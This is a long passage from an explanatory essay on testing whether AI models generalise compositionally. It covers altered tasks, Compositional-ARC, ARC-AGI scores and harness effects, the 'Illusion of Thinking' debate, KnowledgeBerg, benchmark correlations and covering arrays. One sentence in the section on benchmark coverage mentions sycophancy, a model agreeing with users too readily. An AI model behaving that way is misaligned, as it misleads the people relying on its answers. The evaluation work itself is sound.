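Answer keys need particular care when a program generates the values. For example, a booking template could produce a request in which the cheap rate ends before the Toronto colleague starts work. No hour would satisfy that request, so a grader using a key that names one would mark the correct answer wrong. A key can also be wrong if a rule has changed and the key still follows the old one. Running the program to get the answer, as Spiess and colleagues did, avoids most of these errors, but a tester still has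 to check that the grader accepts equivalent ways of writing the answer.

The person who writes an altered task can miss an ambiguity in it because they know what it is supposed to mean. For example, "Keep the room to 200 euros" could refer to the hourly price or the total. These are the same for a one-hour meeting but not for a two-hour one. If a company changes both the wording and the length of the meeting, it might blame the model for a reasonable interpretation. Changing one thing at a time makes such mistakes easier to find, although a test of new combinations eventually has to change several.

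To check whether a drop in accuracy could be due to chance, the company can count how many items switch from right to wrong and how many switch from wrong to right. Suppose it tests the assistant on 40 pairs of requests, and the altered version turns nine right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. If the alteration had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15. The company would have some reason for concern, but it should test more pairs before deciding that the assistant can't handle the change.

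## Invented rules and longer problems

An altered task keeps most of a familiar original, so what a model learned about the original can still help it. A tester can avoid this by making up the rules, showing the model examples that use them one or two at a time, and asking for a combination that the examples leave out. Each set of rules applies to only one question, so the model has to learn the atoms from the question itself, and the tester knows which compounds the model has seen. Lake and Baroni did this with invented words, and other researchers use coloured grids, which need no words.

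### One puzzle from Compositional-ARC

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, generated 100,000 sets of puzzles on grids of ten by ten cells. Each set has its own hidden rules. Three signals (an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain second object) each trigger one change, such as a move, a quarter turn, a reflection, growth in one direction or a new colour. In one set, shape triggers a clockwise turn, colour triggers a move of one cell to the right, and the second object triggers growth to the left:

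| Signals present | Examples shown | What happens to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 2 | It turns |
| Colour | 2 | It moves right |
| Second object | 2 | It grows leftwards |
| Shape and colour | 2 | It turns and moves right |
| Shape and second object | 2 | It turns and grows leftwards |
| Colour and second object | 2 | It moves right and grows leftwards |
| All three | None: this is the question | It turns, moves right and grows leftwards |

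Examples with two signals can show the order of the changes, which examples with one signal leave open. If a horizontal bar two cells long turns upright and then grows leftwards, it becomes a two-by-two square. If it grows first and then turns, it becomes an upright bar three cells long.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network of 5.7 million weights with Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method, on 82,908 of the sets. They reserved some triples of changes for the test, so the network might train on a move, a turn and a reflection together but encounter a move, a turn and growth together only in the test. They also ran an easier version of the test, in which the model sees three examples of the very combination it has to produce:

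| Model | Three examples of the same combination | Only single rules and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-based model tuned for ARC puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, after extra training on the test's examples | not run | 78.2% |
| Small network | 99.9% | 78.3% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly failed even the easier version, so their near-zero scores on the harder one are weak evidence about whether they can combine rules. They usually got an object's colour right, and often its shape, but put it in the wrong place. The result for o3-mini looks more like a composition gap, because its score fell from 64 per cent to almost nothing, and in more than 30 per cent of its errors it applied only one rule when the puzzle needed three. But the researchers ran it at low reasoning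 effort and did not test whether it could apply each rule separately.

The small network's score varied with the choice of reserved triples and averaged 86.7 per cent over four choices. It averaged 75.3 per cent without the examples of single rules and only 21.0 per cent without the examples of pairs. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that going straight from one rule to three is harder than building on pairs. The missing information about order may also have contributed to the low score.

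This is good evidence that a network can learn to combine rules when it has practised on tens of thousands of puzzles of the same design. The language models had no such practice. The Mistral-based model had trained on many ARC-style puzzles, but this didn't help until the researchers adjusted its weights on the examples in the test puzzles. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so they can't adapt this way. However, the language models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better on the puzzles that inspired the test.

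### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

In Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. Nearly every puzzle has its own rule, but nobody has a list of the atoms, so the benchmark tests performance on unfamiliar problems in general and is not a controlled test of combination. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

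ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched the second version on 24 March 2025 and the third on 25 March 2026. Each version has fallen faster than the one before:

| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 5%, GPT-4o in 2024 | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, best entry in the 2025 contest | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
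| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | About 0.5% at launch | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI models for about five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. The July 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which also reports that the model scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra had at least doubled that score.

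The contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so they trail the commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry of December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and that three other teams also passed 85 per cent. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures.

Comparisons with people need some care. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles of the first version. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve each puzzle without training, but one person who attempted all of them could still fail many.

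The third version scores efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level with no more actions than the baseline. About half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the median, so the average person scores well below 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

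### What the two harnesses change

OpenAI had looked into the benchmark because its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 while doing well on other games. It found two causes in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

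OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the effect with the foundation's own runs on games that are not public. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its reasoning between moves and use compaction:

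| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| "None" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large (62.7 against 98.6 per cent). Extra reasoning raises the score a lot on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the other, as one would expect if much of the reasoning repeats work the model has already done. In the last row, "none" oddly scores higher than "low" on the Standard harness. Astra does not accept "none", so these may be runs in which nobody specified a level and the model used its default.

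TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score comes from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. That is still a large improvement in two months.

ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The higher score, from the adapter, is the better guide to whether Astra can learn unfamiliar rules. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about the games that it had not found for itself, so this is a fair way to test its ability. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The lower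 score, from the Standard harness, is a better guide for someone whose software discards a model's reasoning between steps.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5. These are evidently adapter scores, because Faisal gives lower standard scores of 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2 for Fable 5.2 and 49.8 for Argon. OpenAI's model leads with the adapter, while Anthropic's leads on the standard harness. Faisal writes for a small news site, but his adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon match ARC Prize's.

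Other harnesses change more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes one that makes a model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. The paper reports 95.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3 per cent on the same public games. ARC Prize has not verified this result. The team also used a higher effort level to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result, which favours lucky runs. Even a large correction for that would leave most of the gain.

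These results also cast doubt on some explanations of why models fail. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, AI coding agents compared the two models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presents the error patterns found this way as the reason both models scored below 1 per cent. Nobody has shown how many of those errors would remain if the models had kept their earlier reasoning.

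### How new the games are

A near-perfect score doesn't show whether a model can handle any new set of rules or has only become good at this kind of game, because developers can train it on similar games they make themselves, even if they never see the private ones.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for the second possibility. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of a certain genre, but his test can't identify what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind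 ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning.

Both could be right, since practice on a genre can improve general habits such as exploring before acting. Ning's comparison is more useful than another score on similar games because it varies how familiar the combination is. But one game is not enough to establish a competence gap, and ARC-AGI-3 itself does not make this comparison in a controlled way.

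### Multiplying longer numbers

Testers can also test productivity by keeping the rules the same and making the problem longer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew each problem as a graph that connects every intermediate result to the results it depends on. The graph shows the number of steps and the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine products of single digits, plus additions, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 59 per cent of the three-digit problems right and 4 per cent of the four-digit ones. If it failed only through independent slips on the single-digit products, its three-digit score would imply a success rate of about 94 per cent on each product, and it would get about 39 per cent of the four-digit problems right. Accounting for the additions would lower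 this estimate a little, but not to 4 per cent.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but scored close to zero on larger ones, and training it on step-by-step working did not fix this. Its wrong answers often had some digits right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (47 × 83 ends in 1 because 7 × 3 = 21), so a model can learn to predict that digit without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that such models match pieces of calculations from their training data and do not develop a general procedure.

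These scores are out of date, since current models can reason at length or call a calculator. But they show that training on 1.8 million problems was not enough to teach GPT-3 a rule that extends to larger problems.

### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked whether models that reason before answering still have such limits. The team, at Apple, used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

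| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue counters in a row with one empty square | (n + 1)² − 1 moves: 15 for three of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs in a boat for two |
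| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the smallest puzzles, but they did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost completely. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens left. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at roughly the same size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt.

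The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), noted that Claude solved just under 80 per cent of Hanoi puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight. Accumulating errors alone cannot explain this drop. If each move had the same chance of an error, a 78 per cent success rate over the 127 moves needed for seven discs would imply about 61 per cent over the 255 needed for eight.

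The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author and later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke. It still raises serious points. Some models had written that the pattern continued and that they would stop there to save space, and the grader counted these answers as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they did very well.

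The output limit explains less than the reply claimed. A move takes perhaps ten tokens to write, so eight discs need about 2,600 tokens and ten discs about 10,000. Claude's limit was 64,000, enough to write out the solution for 12 discs once. A model's tendency to avoid writing long lists may still be part of the explanation, and that is a matter of elicitation. Asking for a program avoids the long list, but the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model can recall it without being able to follow it.

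Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing items have no solution. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross, but the researchers included larger groups and counted every answer for them as wrong. This mistake doesn't explain the collapse, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable. Shojaee and colleagues report that models could make up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in River Crossing.

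Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight discs, even when asked for the solution in stages so that they didn't have to write it all at once. In River Crossing, when given only solvable puzzles, models easily handled more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat that holds at least four people, and can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and one back. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. The models could produce a long solution that follows a regular pattern, while other models had failed on a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings but requires some search.

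Two more teams changed the system around the model. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave reasoning models tools such as a code interpreter and found that they then beat non-reasoning models at every level of difficulty. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs into single moves. For each move, several fresh calls to a language model received the current position and the method, each call proposed a move, and the system chose one by vote. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Because the researchers supplied the method and their software tracked the position, this is evidence about executing a given rule, and the software made the long solution possible.

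### Length, wording, distractors and new words

The puzzles above get longer in different ways, and some also get harder to search, so the effect of length is difficult to isolate. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell, 2025) is a test in which each source of difficulty can be adjusted separately. Its questions are about relative positions. For example, if the café is north of the library and the bank is east of the café, then the bank is north-east of the library. A generator produced more than five million such items, and a separate logic program verified the answers, which rules out the wrong answer keys that spoiled River Crossing.

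The tester can change four things independently. Changing the depth, which is the number of steps needed to reach the answer, tests productivity. Changing the names and phrasing tests substitutivity. Shuffling the statements or adding irrelevant ones shows whether a model relies on habits such as reading the facts in the order it needs them. The tester can also introduce unfamiliar linguistic elements, which McPheat and colleagues use to test systematicity.

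They report that language models struggled with greater depth and with the new elements, and coped better with changes in names and wording. A model that relied mainly on remembered phrases should do badly when the phrasing changes, but these models were fairly robust to that. Problem length can't explain their trouble with new elements, since the tester can hold depth constant. "Systematicity" is narrower here than in Hadley's scale or Compositional-ARC, because a new word is a new basic unit, which a model may fail to learn before it has anything to combine.

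### What a depth limit means

Some researchers treat a depth limit as a failure of systematic generalisation. The rule for adding two digits is the same for the hundredth pair as for the first, so a learner that has the rule should be able to add numbers of any length. The clearest case is Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3, which had seen every kind of step and still failed at new sizes. In the Hanoi experiment, putting the method in the prompt did not help, which suggests that finding the method was not the obstacle.

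People also fail on longer problems. "The room the colleague booked was full" is easy to understand, but "The room the colleague the client phoned booked was full" is very hard, although it uses the same construction twice. Most linguists blame memory rather than grammar, because people can work out the second sentence with time and a pencil. Marcus concedes that many people go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, found that some versions of that puzzle took people 16 times as long as others with the same underlying structure. They attributed much of the difference to the load each version put on working memory.

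Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted limited memory as an explanation for people's failures but not for those of neural networks. They argued that one can give a computer more memory without changing its program, so it makes sense to say that a mind has a general rule but too little memory to apply it. Adding memory to the networks of 1988 meant adding units and connections, which made a different network. A current language model, however, can gain memory without any change to its weights, by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's score at maximum effort rose by 36 points when the harness preserved more of what the model had worked out.

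The same fact weakens the excuse in other cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had room for 64,000 tokens of working text when it failed at eight discs. A person with a pencil, plenty of paper and the written method would probably finish the 255 moves, slowly and with corrections. None of these studies tested people under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much worse the models were than a careful person.

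A tester can separate the two explanations by giving the model the correct position after, say, 200 moves and asking only for the next one. If the model is as reliable there as at the start, it knows the rule but loses track of the position. If it does worse even when given the position, memory is not the problem. Comparing problems of equal length also helps. Qi and colleagues did this with their board puzzles and still found a gap.

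By these standards, the Tower of Hanoi failures seem to come mostly from difficulty keeping track of the position and writing out every move, since models made the right move almost every time when software tracked the position for them. But River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 crossings, too few for memory or output limits to be a good explanation. The models of early 2025 failed it while managing much longer sequences in the more famous Tower of Hanoi.

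## What average benchmark scores leave out

Few companies that buy an AI assistant will test it on River Crossing or make up their own coloured grids. Most will look at its published benchmark scores, which may miss the failures that purpose-built tests find. This would happen if benchmarks contain few of the combinations that users ask for, benchmarks report averages, and models fail more often on the combinations that benchmarks leave out. A model that often fails on those combinations could then look as good as one that doesn't.

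### How 96 per cent can mean 75

Suppose that 95 per cent of the requests in a booking benchmark are common ones, and the other 5 per cent are rare combinations, such as a converted time with a price that depends on it. Model A solves 99 per cent of the common requests and 40 per cent of the rare ones. Its score is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 40, or 96 per cent. If rare combinations make up 40 per cent of the requests at Ana's company, model A will succeed there only 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 40, or 75 per cent of the time. A model that is slightly worse at common requests could serve the company much better:

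| Model | Common requests | Rare combinations | Benchmark score (5% rare) | Success at Ana's company (40% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 96% | 75% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 95% | 93% |

The example assumes that model A is much worse at rare combinations and that the company needs them much more often than they appear in the benchmark. If rare combinations made up 5 per cent of the company's requests, as they do in the benchmark, 96 per cent would be an accurate forecast. If model A solved 97 per cent of them, the mix of requests would hardly matter. The company can estimate the mix from its own logs, but it can't work out from a single score how much worse the model is at rare combinations.

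### Averages over unequal groups

An average score can hide poor performance on a particular group. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy, but misclassified 34.5 per cent of women with darker skin and 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin. The group with the high error rate is defined by both gender and skin colour, so someone who compared only women with men would have averaged its results with those of women with lighter skin.

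Scores can vary widely between topics within a benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 2024 study found an overall score of 54 per cent, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27 to 74 per cent. An average also depends on how tasks are weighted. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives a task about sports as much influence on the overall score as a task about cause and effect.

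Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break their results down by features likely to affect performance, and publish the result for every test item so that others can do the same. Such reporting was rare when they wrote, and they cite an analysis that found only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

Breaking results down into small groups produces false alarms. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of requests of every kind, and a tester examines 54 combinations with 20 requests each. The chance that any one combination scores 75 per cent or less is about 4 per cent, so two or three of the 54 will probably look weak although none of them is. The tester should test those combinations again on new items before concluding that the model handles them poorly.

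### Which concepts a benchmark contains

Burnell and colleagues also argue that collecting a large dataset and splitting it at random does not ensure that the test covers the problem. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to measure what existing benchmarks cover. This second network translates a language model's internal activity into a few active "concepts" from a dictionary of thousands. Software then gives each concept a label, such as "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams".

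The method produces two numbers for each concept. Coverage is the concept's total activation in a benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts, so a coverage of 1 is average. The model's score on a concept is a weighted average of its results:

score on a concept = the sum over all items of (result × activation) ÷ the sum of the activations

For example, suppose that the concept "time zones" has an activation of 0.8 on one item, 0.2 on another and 0 on a third. If the model fails the first item and solves the other two, its accuracy is 67 per cent, but its score on "time zones" is 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

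The team applied the method to five small open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten common benchmarks covered concepts very unevenly. A few concepts, many about football or the start of a conversation, got far more coverage than average. Another 314, about 1 per cent of the dictionary, were missing from all ten. These included legal concepts and some related to the assistant's own instructions. The method also found weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily.

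This supports the premise about coverage, but only for individual concepts. A benchmark with one item about time zones and another about room prices would cover both concepts, even if no item combined them. Counting the missing concepts also overstates the problem, because many concepts are irrelevant to a benchmark's purpose. A language model judged between 5 and 35 per cent of the Llama concepts relevant to each of the ten benchmarks. The method also can't find gaps in concepts the autoencoder hasn't learned.

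### Knowing facts and knowing the whole set

Most knowledge benchmarks ask for one fact at a time, but many ordinary questions depend on a complete set of facts. For example, to answer whether more constellations are named after animals than after objects, a model must know all 88 official constellations, classify them, count both groups and compare the totals. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests such questions. It has 4,800 multiple-choice questions based on 1,183 closed lists from reference works, with a median of 12 entries per list. Each question has eight to ten options and typically needs about four operations, such as filtering, counting or comparing.

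Eleven open models first had to write out the lists. Their F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a model names every entry and adds no wrong ones, ranged from 5 to 37. On the multiple-choice questions, the models got 16 to 44 per cent right, compared with 10 to 12.5 per cent for guessing.

Incomplete lists alone do not explain the wrong answers. Across individual questions, the quality of a model's list had almost no correlation with whether it answered correctly (0.002). The researchers then tried giving the models help:

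| Help in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| The complete list | 33.9% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 34.1% |
| Both | 46.8% |

With the full list and an instruction to reason, the models still failed more than half of the questions, so they had trouble with the operations as well as the facts. Zhang and colleagues did not test each operation separately, so the remaining failures could just as easily come from one weak step, such as counting, as from combining the steps. Grading may also have lowered some scores, because a reply without an answer in the required format counted as wrong. Mistral-Small-24B wrote some of the best lists (33) but got only 20 per cent of the questions right.

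Stronger models did better. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, scored 65 per cent when told to reason but not given the lists. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of its errors and attributed 42 to missing facts, 38 to faulty operations, 17 to not recognising what the question required and 3 to defects in the test.

KnowledgeBerg therefore measures something that single-fact benchmarks leave out. The main results do not show that those benchmarks also hide differences between models. Showing that would require models with similar scores on the usual benchmarks and very different scores on KnowledgeBerg. Within a model family, larger versions mostly did better, as someone who trusted ordinary benchmarks would expect. Accuracy rose from 24 per cent for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 44 per cent for the best.

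### Scores that rise together

The strongest evidence against the claim is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on about 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

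Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to combine 41 of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale's median correlation with the benchmarks it contains is 0.90, though the lowest is 0.46. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses an earlier version of the data using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and called the common factor g, for general intelligence.

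Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even more dominant factor, with the first component capturing 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. He cites a study of 591 models in which the figure was 66 per cent. Not all researchers find a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

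These studies would not have found such a factor if ability on one kind of task were unrelated to ability on another. A better general score is therefore good evidence that a model will do better on a new benchmark. But the size of the correlations depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. For example, GPT-2, released in 2019, does worse than a 2025 model on nearly all of them, so a sample with many such pairs will show high correlations whatever the benchmarks measure.

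Companies usually choose between models of similar age and strength, for which the factor is probably weaker. When Krakauer split his models by period, the first component's share on four benchmarks was 92 per cent for models from early 2023 to early 2024 and 64 per cent for those released from September 2024. The last group contained only four models, so he treats the fall as suggestive. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives a clearer case. Across 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlated at about 0.5. Within a selected group of 188, the correlation was −0.64, so the models that were better at one were usually worse at the other. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Larger models score higher on both tests, so the scores correlate positively when small and large models are in the same sample.

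Inconsistent testing, by contrast, lowers the correlations between benchmarks. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, the scores Epoch collects from outside sources generally do not come from the same harness. A harness can change a score by tens of points, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks probably reflects differences in set-up rather than ability.

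### Why one factor appears

Krakauer distinguishes a common factor in benchmark scores, which is a statistical regularity, from the claim that a single ability causes it. Scores could also rise together even if the abilities were separate, because models from different companies train on overlapping text and developers optimise for known benchmarks.

Epoch's analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the deep world, a model with a high general score should usually handle a new combination of what it knows, while in the contingent world that would depend on whether the developer had worked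 on something close to it.

The analysis's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, though it is only borderline significant. Models with high values on this component were good at tasks that involve operating software and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. A better test would be to build an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor, though outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

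### From an average to a single request

Strong agreement between benchmarks is compatible with very weak agreement between single items. Suppose that, across a group of models, success on any one item has a correlation of 0.15 with success on any other. The average scores on two separate sets of 100 items will then have a correlation of

(100 × 0.15) ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.15) = 0.95

because the peculiarities of individual items cancel out in each average. The correlation between an average over 100 items and success on one further item is only 0.38, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation on that item.

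Sha and Zhao found that a first component captured 76 per cent of the variation in the six average scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In their analyses of individual items, the first component captured 34 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 15 to 17 per cent on two versions of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks.

Some of the remaining variation in pass-or-fail results comes from chance rather than stable weaknesses. Sha and Zhao warn that this makes a benchmark seem to measure more separate abilities than it does. On BigCodeBench, only eight or nine components were larger than those produced by randomly shuffling the results.

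The general factor can therefore forecast a model's average score. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts a value on its index into an expected score. But the factor can't show which items a model will fail. Two models that each solve 90 per cent of booking requests could have the same value on any general scale, even if one fails at random and the other fails every request in which the price depends on a converted hour. The company has to test that combination to tell the two models apart.

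### Covering every pair

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Software engineers, who had this problem long before language models, test all the small combinations of settings instead of all the complete ones. To do this for Ana's assistant, her company would first choose factors, which are features of a request that could matter, and a few values for each. With four factors and three values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible kinds of request. These nine contain every pair of values at least once:

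| Colleague's city | Room price | Budget rule | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Flat | None | 1 hour |
| Toronto | Depends on the hour | Limit per hour | 90 minutes |
| Toronto | Depends on the weekday | Limit on the total | 2 hours |
| Nairobi | Flat | Limit per hour | 2 hours |
| Nairobi | Depends on the hour | Limit on the total | 1 hour |
| Nairobi | Depends on the weekday | None | 90 minutes |
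| Kathmandu | Flat | Limit on the total | 90 minutes |
| Kathmandu | Depends on the hour | None | 2 hours |
| Kathmandu | Depends on the weekday | Limit per hour | 1 hour |

A table like this is a covering array. The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 combinations. Each request contains six of them, so including all 54 takes at least nine requests.

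*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of all valid combinations of t factor values that appear in a set of data. The nine requests have a two-way coverage of 100 per cent, but a three-way coverage of only 33 per cent, since they contain 36 of the 108 possible triples. Ana's original request had a Toronto colleague, a price that depends on the hour, a limit on the total and a length of one hour. The table includes each of the six pairs in her request but not all four values together, so an assistant that failed only on that full combination would pass all nine tests.

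In ordinary software, tests of small combinations find most faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which two-way tests could find more than 70 per cent of faults and three-way tests about 90 per cent. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) reports that two-way tests could have found 97 per cent of the defects in 15 years of recalled medical devices. Twenty factors with three values each have about 3.5 billion complete combinations, but the number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

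These results concern programs in which a given setting triggers the same fault every time. A language model's failures may depend on many features at once and vary between attempts, so a company would need separate evidence that covering arrays work for these models before relying on them.

### Coverage tests on AI models

Cody and colleagues trained a small network to recognise upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region on a map of similar images drawn by another network. They then separated the test images that contained only familiar pairs of values from those with at least one pair that never occurred in training:

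| Rotation | Accuracy with only familiar pairs | Accuracy with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 96% | 81% |
| 45 degrees | 49% | 18% |

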